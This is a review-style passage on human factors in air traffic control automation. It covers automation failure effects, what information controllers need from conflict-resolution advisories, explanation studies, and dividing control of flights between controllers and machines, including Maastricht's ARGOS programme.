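The controllers in Rovira and Parasuraman's study seem to have noticed that something was wrong. They felt more confident about working without the automation after using the imperfect version than after using the reliable one. Noticing did not prevent their performance from falling, however.

Researchers have studied faulty advice on resolving conflicts less than faulty detection. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested a resolution adviser together with a side-view display of the traffic, which let controllers see heights directly. Both aids improved performance and situation awareness for novices and professionals, in light and heavy traffic, even when the adviser was imperfect. But an imperfect adviser is right most of the time, so average performance can improve even if controllers respond worse to the bad advice. The side view may also have helped controllers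 check the adviser's proposals independently. If so, the result supports providing such a display, but is weaker evidence that controllers cope well with bad advice without one.

### The higher the tree

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defend the view that a machine's errors harm performance more as the machine takes over more of the task. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. The lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

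The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and counted two results as different only if the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures the correlation between two rankings on a scale from −1 to +1.

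| As the degree of automation rises | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload as operators rate it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The benefit of automation in routine work was clearer than the harm when the automation failed. The researchers found no level of automation low enough to bring the benefits without the harm, which casts doubt on the common advice to choose a medium level.

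Their most striking finding comes from six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information, such as a detection aid, with automation that also selects or carries out an action, such as an advisory. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and that they lose this awareness when the machine chooses for them. They advise keeping operators involved in decisions wherever recovery from a failure is a serious concern, much as the National Research Council's panel had advised in 1998.

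The evidence for that number is weak. Only two of the six experiments are listed in the meta-analysis as measuring performance after a failure, and both share authors with it. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the overall results. The idea remains plausible, and it agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people lose less awareness when they keep more control. But a developer deciding whether to add advisories to a detection aid should not treat −0.90 as a measurement of what will happen to controllers.

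Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks, and the sharpest challenge has come from a more realistic setting. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system, by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, and had to respond when a valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Neither workload nor performance in handling the failure changed detectably.

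Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system that was helping the crews did not. An aid that keeps working could well make it easier to deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant readings had been. Someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and the study gave this little weight.
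- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off between routine work and failure.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each point and kept their conclusion. They best answered the objection about numbers, by adding data from two more scenarios. This larger analysis had much more power to detect an effect of automation, but response times and task performance still showed none. They also think the operators' complaints may partly reflect unfamiliarity with new automation.

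The objection about the valve is harder to answer, and it matters for air traffic control. The study resembles a case in which the advisory is sound but B's pilot does not turn, and the controller has to notice and recover while the tool continues to work. This problem is real and probably common, and the nuclear results suggest that automation need not make it worse. But they provide little evidence about how a controller would handle an advisory to turn B into the path of another aircraft.

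The argument over one experiment stems from a disagreement about what laboratory models can do. Jamieson and Skraaning hold that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody should expect to deduce control-room performance from results in simple tasks. They would rather build principles from studies of complex work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design. This may keep the model usable, but every elaboration needed for a particular setting makes it less useful to a designer who wants a prediction before building anything.

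Accident reports, which Wickens and colleagues also mention, are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. They often name loss of awareness under automation as a possible cause, but accident investigations do not count the flights on which the same automation prevented an error. Given the dispute, the safest course for a designer is to test whether professionals doing the intended job can recover when the tool itself gives wrong answers.

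Tests of how operators handle a tool's failures are difficult to make realistic. Many experiments include several failures in a session, and people usually catch later failures better than the first, so the results may overstate how well operators would catch errors in a real tool that fails once a year. The failures also tend to come at random, which may lead experiments to understate operators' ability. A controller who has learned over months that a tool predicts climbs badly can check the climbs and leave level flights to the software, but a participant facing random failures has no such pattern to learn.

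## What information does the operator need from the system?

A controller who receives an advisory must decide, sometimes within half a minute, whether the conflict is real, whether the proposed manoeuvre is safe, whether it is better than the controller's own plan, and whether the system is working within its limits. Information is worth showing if a different value would change one of these decisions.

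### Four decisions about A and B

Suppose the system displays "B left 10 degrees" at minute 0. Its prediction that the aircraft will pass 2.8 miles apart assumes that both hold their headings, stay level and fly at 480 knots over the ground. If B is up to 5 per cent faster or slower than that, they could pass anywhere from 1.4 to 4.4 miles apart, which is still a conflict. There is no conflict if B is flying at less than about 446 knots.

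A display that shows only "2.8 miles" gives the controller nothing to check. If it also shows the assumed speed of 480 knots, the controller can compare that with B's measured speed on the radar. Pérez-Castán and colleagues interviewed nine controllers after trials of their tool at Malmö in November 2025, and found that the controllers routinely make such comparisons. The controllers knew that trajectory predictions often rely on old wind data. Assumptions about a pilot's intentions matter as much as assumptions about speed, because if B's pilot is about to start a descent, there may be no conflict.

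To judge whether the turn is safe, the controller needs the resulting gap with A (8 miles), the gap with the nearest other aircraft, and the latest time to act. The 10-degree turn preserves 5 miles of separation if B starts it by about minute 3. A 5-degree turn does so only if B starts within 50 seconds. The latest time to act differs from the 30-second expiry time in Pérez-Castán and colleagues' tool, which is the longest delay the software has checked. A controller who sees only a 30-second countdown might rush a decision that could wait nearly three minutes.

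To compare the advice with another plan, the controller needs to know the alternatives and the system's aim. If the controller had meant to turn B right to pass in front of A, it would help to know that this takes a turn of just over 15 degrees, while passing behind takes just over 4. Pérez-Castán and colleagues' tool stores this kind of information. In a test with modified Swiss traffic, it considered nine manoeuvres for a pair two minutes from their closest point of approach. It rejected seven and recorded why, six of them because of a conflict with the same third aircraft. A controller who had planned to climb the lower aircraft could see immediately why that would fail. Both remaining manoeuvres needed coordination with the next sector, which the controller would also benefit from knowing before accepting one.

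The last decision depends on what information the system lacks. The nine controllers described formal agreements between sectors, unwritten local habits and speed restrictions that the prototype did not fully account for. Neighbouring sectors can also have different separation minima, from 3 miles to 20. A turn that leaves A and B 5.4 miles apart is legal in their current sector but might not be in the next.

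| Decision | Information needed | For A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conflict real? | Predicted gap and time; assumed intentions, speeds and wind; effect of likely errors | 2.8 miles in 5.25 minutes, if both stay level at 480 knots; no conflict if B is below about 446 knots |
| Is the proposal safe? | Gap after the manoeuvre; effect on other traffic; latest time to start | 8 miles from A; distance from the nearest third aircraft; start by minute 3 |
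| Is it better than the controller's plan? | The system's aim; alternatives and reasons for rejecting them; later instructions and coordination | 5 degrees left leaves 5.4 miles; a right turn must exceed 15 degrees; B needs a second instruction to rejoin its route |
| Is the system within its limits? | Age and source of the data; missing information; situations that it often predicts badly | Time of the last wind update; no record of a request that B's pilot has just made by radio |

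Pérez-Castán and colleagues list ten questions that their tool should answer, including which aircraft should move, whether the solution is free of conflicts and whether the controller must later return the aircraft to its route. The list covers most of the second and third rows but little of the first and last. None of the questions is about what wind the prediction assumes, how uncertain the prediction is or what data are missing. As the previous section showed, these are the areas where a correctly working program goes wrong without reporting a fault.

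### Frameworks for choosing what to show

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels: perception, understanding and projection. The levels are useful for checking a display, because a display may show exact aircraft positions and still leave the controller to work out where all the aircraft are going. But they concern the traffic, and a controller with an advisory system also has to understand the system.

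Jessie Chen and colleagues applied the three levels to the information a machine gives about itself in their 2014 Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Level 1 is what the machine is doing or proposing, level 2 is its reasoning, and level 3 is the outcome it predicts, including the uncertainty. An advisory at level 1 would be "B left 10 degrees". Level 2 might add that passing behind A takes a smaller turn than passing in front. Level 3 would add that B should pass 8 miles from A, or between 6.8 and 9.3 miles if its speed is within 5 per cent of the forecast.

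Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, object that the model does not explicitly cover how the machine reached its decision, which operators may want to know when the machine does something unexpected. They also agree with earlier researchers that a predicted outcome is a type of information and not necessarily a higher level. For example, a busy controller may want only the predicted gap.

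In ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, designers first study the work to identify the limits that physics and procedures place on any solution, then draw those limits on the display. Zou and Borst give the example of a drone's battery. A battery symbol shows the remaining charge, but the operator still has to work out how far the drone can go. An ellipse on the map shows everywhere the drone can still reach, which helps the operator choose a route. Because people and machines face the same limits, the operator can also use the ellipse to judge a machine's proposal or find an alternative.

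Zou and Borst combine these approaches in a taxonomy for automated drone traffic near airports, with three kinds of transparency:

- Operational transparency covers the proposed solution, its purpose and its expected outcome.
- Domain transparency covers the limits on any solution, such as separation minima and battery range.
- Engineering transparency covers the other solutions that the software explored, the costs it assigned to them and how it searched.

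They turned this into 20 items of information and asked 12 controllers and 12 drone experts to rate how useful each would be. Participants considered a simple case with one drone, a case in which the automation failed, and a busy case with several drones. Most thought transparency was important for supervising the system, especially when the automation failed. In normal operations, they generally preferred operational information to engineering information. One controller said transparency would not affect acceptance because the number of aircraft in flight mattered more.

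Participants also sorted the items into their own groups, which were close to the taxonomy. This is only mild support for the taxonomy, because some items in the same category had very similar wording, such as the "predicted location" and the "predicted start time" of a loss of separation. The ratings are also opinions about a system that participants had not used, so they are better evidence of what operators expect to need than of what would improve their decisions.

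### How a solution-space display works

A solution-space display applies the ecological approach to conflicts. It shows which headings and speeds are open to an aircraft and leaves the choice to the controller. According to Zou and colleagues, Maastricht's LORD display and the diagram that MAHALO used both rest on a construction called the velocity obstacle. For B, it works as follows:

1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around A.
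2. From B's position, draw the two lines that just touch the circle. They form a wedge, slightly under 10 degrees wide in this case. If B's motion relative to A points into the wedge, the aircraft will lose separation.
3. Shift the wedge by A's velocity, which is 8 miles a minute to the east. The wedge now applies to B's own heading and speed.
4. Around B, draw a ring that contains every velocity B can fly, with its slowest speed at the inner edge and its fastest at the outer edge. Shade the part of the ring that lies inside the wedge.
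5. Repeat this for every other aircraft nearby. The unshaded part of the ring is the solution space.

At B's present speed, the shaded headings run from about 4 degrees left of its present course to 15 degrees right. B's course is inside the shaded area, so the aircraft are in conflict. The controller can see that the nearest way out of that area is a small left turn. Slowing B by about 34 knots would also work, but speeding up would not, because B would need to fly at about 627 knots, far faster than an ordinary jet can fly in still air.

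The display is particularly good at showing side effects. Suppose a third aircraft blocks headings from 8 to 20 degrees left. The proposed 10-degree turn then lies in a shaded area, while a 6-degree turn is clear and leaves 5.9 miles between B and A. A written explanation that "B will pass 8 miles behind A" would still be true, but it would not reveal the conflict with the third aircraft.

However, the sharp edges of the shaded area can mislead the operator, because they are calculated as if every aircraft will keep its present heading and speed. If B is 5 per cent faster than the speed used in the calculation, the left edge moves from about 4 degrees to almost 7, which is why the 5-degree turn fails in the tailwind described earlier. A designer could add a paler border to show this uncertainty, but the picture would be more complicated and fewer headings would look open.

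Zou and colleagues review two displays related to this diagram. One marks the places along an aircraft's track where it would meet other traffic. The other marks where the controller could safely place a single extra waypoint. They report that such displays help controllers but often do not lead them to the most efficient solution, while optimising software finds better routes that are harder to understand. With their own algorithm, they try to combine efficient routes with solutions that controllers can understand.

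The search starts by marking every point on a 2.5-mile grid that the aircraft can reach without a conflict. It excludes turns of more than 60 degrees, turning points less than 10 miles apart, and routes that add more than 300 seconds. Then it moves to the most promising point, marks what the aircraft could reach from there, and repeats this until it reaches the exit. The interface can draw the search as a tree of possible routes, together with the limits that ruled out other routes. In simulated Dutch traffic with 20 aircraft at one level, the fastest version found a conflict-free path for 91 per cent of aircraft with one turning point and 99 per cent with up to five.

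Even a search that anyone can inspect has limits that the controller must know about. To save time, the fastest version keeps only one way of arriving at each point, so it can report "No route found" when a route exists. A controller who sees that message is probably already in a difficult situation. The algorithm also ignores changes of level and speed, the time an aircraft takes to turn, and errors in the predicted trajectories. Zou and colleagues suggest a wider separation buffer to cover such errors, and say controllers should know about the assumption.

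The controller also needs to see how much weight the system gives each of its goals. When Zou and colleagues shifted most of the weight from short delays to wide separation, the average delay with 20 aircraft rose from 13 seconds to 74, while the average minimum gap between pairs of aircraft grew only from 39 miles to 41. Without knowing the weights, a controller could not tell whether the system proposed a long detour to avoid a hazard or because it was set to favor wide separation.

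Zou and colleagues did not test the algorithm with controllers, and they distinguish a process that someone can inspect from one that people understand.

### Do controllers want explanations?

All of this assumes that controllers want to know why the system proposes what it does. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries whether they do. (ATCO means air traffic controller.) In video sessions of at least two hours, the controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing the level of another. They then said whether they would need an explanation for each of 11 goals they might have. The table shows nine of these goals.

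| Goal or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Documenting the decision in a report | 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the system | 6 |
| Understanding why two similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the advice | 4 |
| Making a small improvement to the advice | 4 |
| Weighing the effects on another sector | 4 |
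| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Using advice that matches the controller's own plan | 1, on request |

The other two goals were to ensure that the advice was safe and to check it for bias, such as always favouring the higher aircraft. Controllers expressed a strong need for explanations for these goals too.

The need for explanations was clearest in the tasks that controllers cared about least. When they ranked the 11 goals by importance, safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, and reports and conversations with supervisors came last, with 9.25 and 9.5. The differences between the rankings were not statistically significant overall, which is unsurprising with eight people. But the pattern suggests that much of the demand for explanations comes from paperwork, which controllers do after the traffic has gone. A system could meet this demand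 by keeping a good record of the information it had and what it proposed, without adding anything to the radar screen.

The replies suggest that explanations may not win over controllers who doubt the system. Five of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they doubted the system, and one said that distrust would make any explanation "likely to be met with skepticism". Others thought an explanation could completely change their decision if it revealed something they had missed. The group was evenly divided on whether they needed an explanation when they disagreed with the system's advice. One controller saw no reason to read about advice they had already rejected.

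These answers were to a hypothetical question, and only three of the eight were qualified for area control, the kind of work that A and B involve. The study can help show why controllers might want explanations, but it cannot establish how often they would use them.

ARTIMATION, a SESAR project, tested explanations with something for people to look at. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe its test of a conflict-resolution tool with 21 participants, about half of them students and the rest mostly instructors or former controllers. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading to a conflict and then studied a proposed solution for up to a minute. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions. The tool presented its solutions in three formats:

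- The "black box" showed the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the minimum distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the software had found safe routes and red areas where routes led to conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution as a series of pictures, with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late.

The table gives average scores from 1 to 5. Nearly all are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from only nine of the 21 participants.

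| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
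| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

The explanations made the solutions harder to understand and left participants no better informed about why the system had proposed them. The second result is more damaging because the explanations were mainly meant to convey those reasons. Confidence and situation awareness rose slightly, but differences of 0.1 to 0.3 mean little in a group this small. If confidence did rise while understanding stayed the same, that would be concerning.

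Despite its name, the black box display showed the minimum distance between the aircraft, which is probably the most useful single number for checking a proposal. The test therefore compared a basic display that already supported the safety decision with two that added more information. We can learn little from it about a display that shows only a heading.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, draw on both ARTIMATION and MAHALO, in which greater transparency had, if anything, made controllers respond slightly less favourably. They conclude that when time is short, the system would need to show only the separation its advice aims for. They would keep fuller explanations for work without time pressure and for cases where the controller disagrees with the system or understands the situation poorly. The Malmö controllers'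 request for extensive explanations of advisories conflicts with this less than it first appears to, because they wanted the explanations as early as possible, while there was still time to assess them.

### Evidence from ships

Research on ships has produced more encouraging results. In a doctoral thesis at the University of South-Eastern Norway, Koen van de Merwe studied people who supervise ships that avoid collisions automatically. The work began with a review of 17 articles on transparency. According to Van de Merwe (2023), the review showed that transparency had a promising effect on operators' performance without adding to their mental workload, both when they respond to a machine's proposals and when they supervise it.

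To find out what a supervisor needs, van de Merwe then observed and interviewed 11 navigators and developed displays in workshops with five. The design has four layers: the objects the system has detected, the risk it has calculated, the actions it plans and the action it is carrying out. These closely match the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000. A supervisor can therefore trace an odd manoeuvre to its cause. If the ship turns towards a fishing boat, for example, the layers show whether the system failed to detect the boat or detected it and judged the risk to be low.

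In an experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 navigators interpreted information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The system's transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The thesis treats this as support for transparency in supervisory work.

This experiment measured human performance, so it is stronger evidence on that point than ARTIMATION's opinion scores. People often dislike a display that helps them, or like one that does not. But the navigators' task was to interpret what the system showed, which is where a transparent display is most likely to help. A controller has to interpret an advisory while talking to pilots and watching perhaps 18 other aircraft. Navigators also have longer to read the display, because encounters between ships usually develop more slowly than A and B's five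 minutes. The ship results therefore apply most directly to a controller who supervises an automatic system in quiet traffic.

### The costs of showing more

Every added item takes up display space and attention that the controller needs for the traffic. Zou and colleagues left the cells that mark unreachable areas out of their illustration to avoid clutter, even though it explained the route of only one aircraft. Showing all 20 of Zou and Borst's items for each advisory would make a display unusable in a busy sector, even if controllers rated every item as useful.

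Reading also takes time, about ten seconds for a 40-word explanation at four words a second. For A and B that delay is almost harmless, since starting the 10-degree turn ten seconds later reduces the gap by only 0.16 of a mile. It matters more for the rest of the sector, because most of the reading time would be taken from the controller's scan. Controllers in MUFASA took about five seconds to answer an advisory, and ten seconds of reading would triple that for every advisory.

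An explanation may also persuade the controller without providing new evidence. For example, the explanation "B will pass 8 miles behind A" comes from the same forecast as the advice to turn B. If the wind data are wrong, the explanation contains the same error but still seems to confirm the advice. Stating the assumed speed is less reassuring but more useful, because the controller can check that speed against the radar.

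A confidence score is meant to warn the controller when the advice is weak, but a single number does not show why the advice is doubtful, so it gives the operator little help in deciding what to check. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) tested such a score in a simple ship collision-avoidance task with a highly reliable but imperfect aid. The aid sometimes gave a single measure of confidence, linked to the actual difficulty of the situation. The score did not succeed in stopping people from following the aid more or less often than was warranted.

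Explanations written for the record have a similar problem. Two of the controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study liked the idea that AI could write a report "in a way that protects me". But an investigator needs to know what the system displayed and what the controller knew at the time, and a persuasive account written afterwards could make both harder to establish. The record should therefore consist of the data, the advice and the times, with any written explanation kept separate.

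Several of the controllers in that study suggested showing explanations only on request, for instance with a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic. This would keep the screen clear and suits most of the third decision, the comparison with the controller's own plan. It works less well for the fourth, because the controllers who trust the system have no reason to press the button, yet they most need to know that the wind data are an hour old or that B is flying 40 knots slower than the prediction assumes. The software can detect both problems, so it should display a warning automatically. It cannot detect a pilot's spoken request or an unwritten local agreement that nobody has entered, so controllers have to learn about those gaps in training.

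## Can the work be divided by flight or by workload instead of by task?

A controller needs so much information about an advisory because the software and the controller work on the same conflict one after the other. The software proposes a turn for aircraft B, and the controller has to reconstruct enough of the problem to judge the proposal. Under flight-based allocation, the machine has full control of some aircraft and the controller has full control of the others, so neither has to approve the other's decisions. Adaptive allocation instead changes the division of work over time, usually by giving the machine more to do as the controller gets busier.

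### Whole flights for each partner

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) makes the main argument for dividing the work by flight. When designers divide it by task, the machine typically takes some of the steps and the controller checks the result. Checking a proposed turn can take as long as finding one, so the controller may save no effort. The paper compares the machine to a trainee whose instructor has to watch every action. As the machine takes over more steps, the controller controls less and supervises more, and risks losing awareness and skill.

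If the controller and the machine each handle whole flights, they can work in parallel. The controller still does everything from scanning to monitoring, but for fewer aircraft, and so keeps practising the full job. The controller doesn't have to approve the machine's decisions for its own flights, so handing them over should reduce the controller's workload. Automation can grow by taking on more flights instead of more steps. The paper's examples are trains on dedicated tracks and Waymo's cars, which drive themselves only within set areas.

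The comparison with trains is weak because a train on its own track does not meet other traffic, while A and B share airspace. A controller who keeps only the difficult flights also loses routine contact with the easy ones, which may have helped controllers find conflicts sooner in the study by Edwards and colleagues.

### Which flights are basic?

Under this plan, the machine would handle "basic" flights, which need little attention, such as an airliner crossing the sector at a constant high level. The controller would keep "complex" flights, which change level or may interfere with several others. A rule based only on level changes would class both A and B as basic, although they are about to lose separation, so the rule must also depend on the surrounding traffic.

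*Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes a single flight complex. Fifteen Maastricht controllers each viewed 36 still pictures of real traffic in a familiar sector, with one flight added to each picture. They marked the aircraft that made the added flight harder to handle and rated that flight's complexity from 0 to 100.

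Five controllers judged each picture, and all five agreed on 86 per cent of the surrounding aircraft. But nearly all of this agreement was about aircraft that didn't matter. At least one controller marked an aircraft in 408 cases, and all five marked it in only 89 of those.

The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict which aircraft the controllers would mark. Where the controllers were unanimous, the model identified 79 of the 89 aircraft that mattered and wrongly picked 8 of the 1,860 that did not. The most useful predictor was the predicted distance at the closest point of approach, followed by whether the two flights' levels would overlap.

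A second model predicted the complexity ratings poorly, explaining about a sixth of the variation (R² = 0.16). Even this may overstate how well a working system would perform, because the model's inputs described only the aircraft that the controllers had marked, and a working system would have to identify those first.

Allocating flights requires only a cut-off below which a flight counts as basic, not an exact rating. The study could not set one, partly because a technical fault lost most of the controllers' answers about which flights they would be willing to hand over. Giving a complex flight to the machine is a more serious mistake than giving a basic flight to the controller, because the machine may be unable to handle it, while the controller only has a little extra work. A doctoral thesis by de Rooij (2025), *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, therefore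 recommends leaving doubtful flights with the controller. This makes an imperfect model safer to use but leaves fewer flights for the machine.

### A mixed conflict between A and B

Suppose the machine is responsible for aircraft A and the controller for aircraft B. The conflict between A and B is now a mixed conflict, and either partner could resolve it alone. The controller could turn B 10 degrees left, so that it passes 8 miles behind A. The machine could turn A 20 degrees right, perhaps because A's route bends south anyway, so that it passes 7.5 miles behind B. If both turns happen at minute 0, the aircraft pass only 2.4 miles apart, closer than if nobody had acted. At equal speeds, a left turn by one aircraft cancels the effect of an equal right turn by the other. Level changes can fail in the same way, for instance if both aircraft climb 1,000 feet.

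To avoid this, the controller and the machine each need information about what the other will do as well as what it has already done. The controller needs to know whether the machine has detected the conflict, whether it will move A, and where A will start any climb or descent. The machine needs information about the controller's plan to turn B in two minutes, but that plan may exist only in the controller's head.

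de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, suggest copying how pairs of controllers at Maastricht keep each other informed. The planning controller can flag a possible conflict on the tactical controller's screen, and when the planning controller sends an instruction by data link, the aircraft's label briefly changes colour. A machine could do both.

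At least one aircraft in a conflict still has to maneuver. The first four rules in the table come from the 2022 paper. The last comes from flight-centric control, in which human controllers are responsible for individual flights instead of sectors.

| Rule | What happens to A and B | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The controller resolves every mixed conflict | The controller turns B | The controller may not have been watching A |
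| The controller hands over the second flight | The machine gets B too and moves either aircraft | The machine may also give B instructions that the controller did not want |
| The machine proposes a solution | A turn for B needs the controller's approval; a turn for A could go ahead unless vetoed | The controller is checking advice again |
| The machine moves its own flight | The machine turns A | Moving B might be better, and the partners may keep reacting to each other |
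| The less affected flight moves | Software compares the detours and tells one partner to act | The answer may be close: a 5-degree left turn by either aircraft gives the same 5.4 miles |

None of these rules is clearly best. A designer can avoid some of the problem by having flights that are likely to interact assigned to the same partner before they enter the sector.

### What controllers did when they could choose

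*Flight-Based Control Allocation* also reports a simulation with six Maastricht controllers, who had nearly 15 years' experience on average. Each worked the same 90 minutes of traffic, with 15 to 30 aircraft present at a time. The machine kept its own flights apart by changing their levels, but it could not turn them or give them shortcuts. The controller had to resolve all mixed conflicts.

Each controller saw a different suggested allocation, shown by the colour of the aircraft labels, and could move any flight to or from the machine at any time. One suggestion assigned every flight to the machine, another assigned every flight to the controller, and the rest divided flights by sector or by whether they would change level by more than 2,000 feet. The table shows how far three of the controllers departed from the suggestions.

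| Controller and group of flights | Suggested share of flight time for the machine | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| First: little or no level change | 0% | 76% |
| First: larger level change | 100% | 83% |
| Second: little or no level change | 100% | 97% |
| Second: larger level change | 0% | 66% |
| Third: Jever sector | 100% | 95% |
| Third: Delta sector | 0% | 46% |

The third controller followed the suggestions most closely. Most of the others largely ignored them, partly because the suggestions did not account for interactions between flights. Controllers were reluctant to delegate a single flight when they were handling the flights around it themselves. They also changed the allocation during a flight, for example by keeping an aircraft while it climbed through other traffic and delegating it once it was level and clear of conflicts.

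The machine's limits were another reason. Controllers often took a flight for less than a minute, gave it a shortcut and handed it back. They controlled flights for 23 per cent of total flight time but issued 51 per cent of the instructions.

The work was therefore partly divided by task again. The controllers gave all the turns and shortcuts, while the machine gave 70 per cent of the level changes. The machine controlled the aircraft for more than three-quarters of the flight time, but the controllers remained responsible for them and so did a lot of supervising. A more capable machine would need less help, but controllers might then hand over even more and practise less.

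The controllers trusted the machine little after a short training session but more once they had seen it work, and most came to find it at least somewhat useful. All six said they paid less attention to the machine's flights. In the only mixed conflict that became urgent, the short-term alert surprised the controller, who had not noticed the machine's flight in "a sea of blue aircraft" (blue marked the machine's flights).

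Delegating more flights was not associated with lower workload ratings. However, workload was low throughout, with no radio calls, no wind and no delay before pilots responded, so the simulation is weak evidence about busy periods. It also had no comparison group using an advisory system, so it isn't evidence that working in parallel is better than checking advice.

### Keeping interacting flights together

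In a follow-up described in de Rooij's thesis, 14 controllers worked 25 minutes of traffic based on real radar data from the Brussels sectors. The machine controlled roughly half the flights, and the controllers could not change the allocation. The machine could now give shortcuts, and it warned the controller of any mixed conflict it detected up to eight minutes ahead.

Each controller tried two ways of dividing the flights. In the flow-based split, the machine handled flights that changed level by less than 5,000 feet, plus arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. For the interaction-based split, software simulated the traffic in advance and put flights in the same group if they might come within 10 miles of each other.

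With the interaction-based split, the controllers used a measuring tool to check significantly fewer mixed pairs and more pairs of their own flights. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred this split, two preferred the flow-based split and three had no preference. Total distance flown hardly differed. Workload was significantly lower with the interaction-based split only in the last five minutes, when controllers happened to have 46 per cent of the flights, compared with 63 per cent under the flow-based split.

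All eight short-term conflict alerts occurred with the flow-based split, each with a different controller, but one fault caused most of them. The machine did not account for a local agreement about where flights to Amsterdam should reach a lower level, so it brought them down late, into the path of a westbound flight under the controller's control. The alerts therefore support adding local agreements to the machine at least as much as they support keeping interacting flights together.

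### ARGOS at Maastricht

According to de Rooij, Maastricht is the first air traffic control provider to adopt this strategy, in its ARGOS programme. (The name stands for ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System.) The programme aims to automate planning, support controllers with complex traffic, and fully automate the control of basic traffic. Its levels of automation, which differ from Sheridan's, are as follows:

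| ARGOS level | What the system does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Controls all flights |
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and sends approved instructions by data link | Approves or rejects each plan, or asks for a revision |
| 2 | Controls the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Controls the rest and can take back individual flights |
| 3 | Controls all flights and alerts the controller when one is outside its "comfort zone" | Monitors on request or takes back the flights concerned, which returns the system to level 2 |
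| 4 | Controls all flights | Has no role |

Maastricht plans to use levels 1 to 3, and only level 2 is flight-based allocation. Level 1 is an advisory system, which Maastricht would introduce gradually to test the software and let controllers gain trust in it. Level 3 makes the controller a supervisor. The programme would therefore use both arrangements that de Rooij, Tisza and Borst criticise.

In their complexity study, de Rooij and colleagues instead describe a final stage in which the machine would run an entire sector of basic traffic, and the controller would neither monitor it nor be responsible for it. Controllers wouldn't have to watch a machine for hours, but if the machine met something it couldn't handle, no controller would have been following the traffic.

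Maastricht could use the effort ARGOS saves to give the same number of staff larger or busier sectors. The controllers might then be as busy as before, with a greater number of complex flights to handle themselves and more machine-controlled flights they have barely looked at. None of the simulations tested this.

ARGOS was evidently still a prototype in mid-2026. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) records a contract signed on 23 July, worth an estimated €510,000. The Maastricht centre (MUAC) already uses two supporting tools: the LORD display and, since 2020, colours that mark occupied levels in the menus where controllers enter instructions. Both help with any kind of traffic, but neither controls a flight.

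### Changing the division as workload rises

A fixed boundary between basic and complex flights does not account for how busy the controller is. An overflight that takes little effort in a quiet sector may overload the controller during a storm. The system changes the division in adaptive allocation, the controller changes it in adaptable allocation, and some designs allow both.

The research that de Rooij reviews includes adaptive systems triggered by signs of high mental workload, including brain activity, and others triggered when an operator's decisions get worse. Decision quality is more directly related to safety, but by the time the system detects a decline, the controller may already have made a mistake. Brain activity could give an earlier warning, but measuring it requires the controller to wear sensors.

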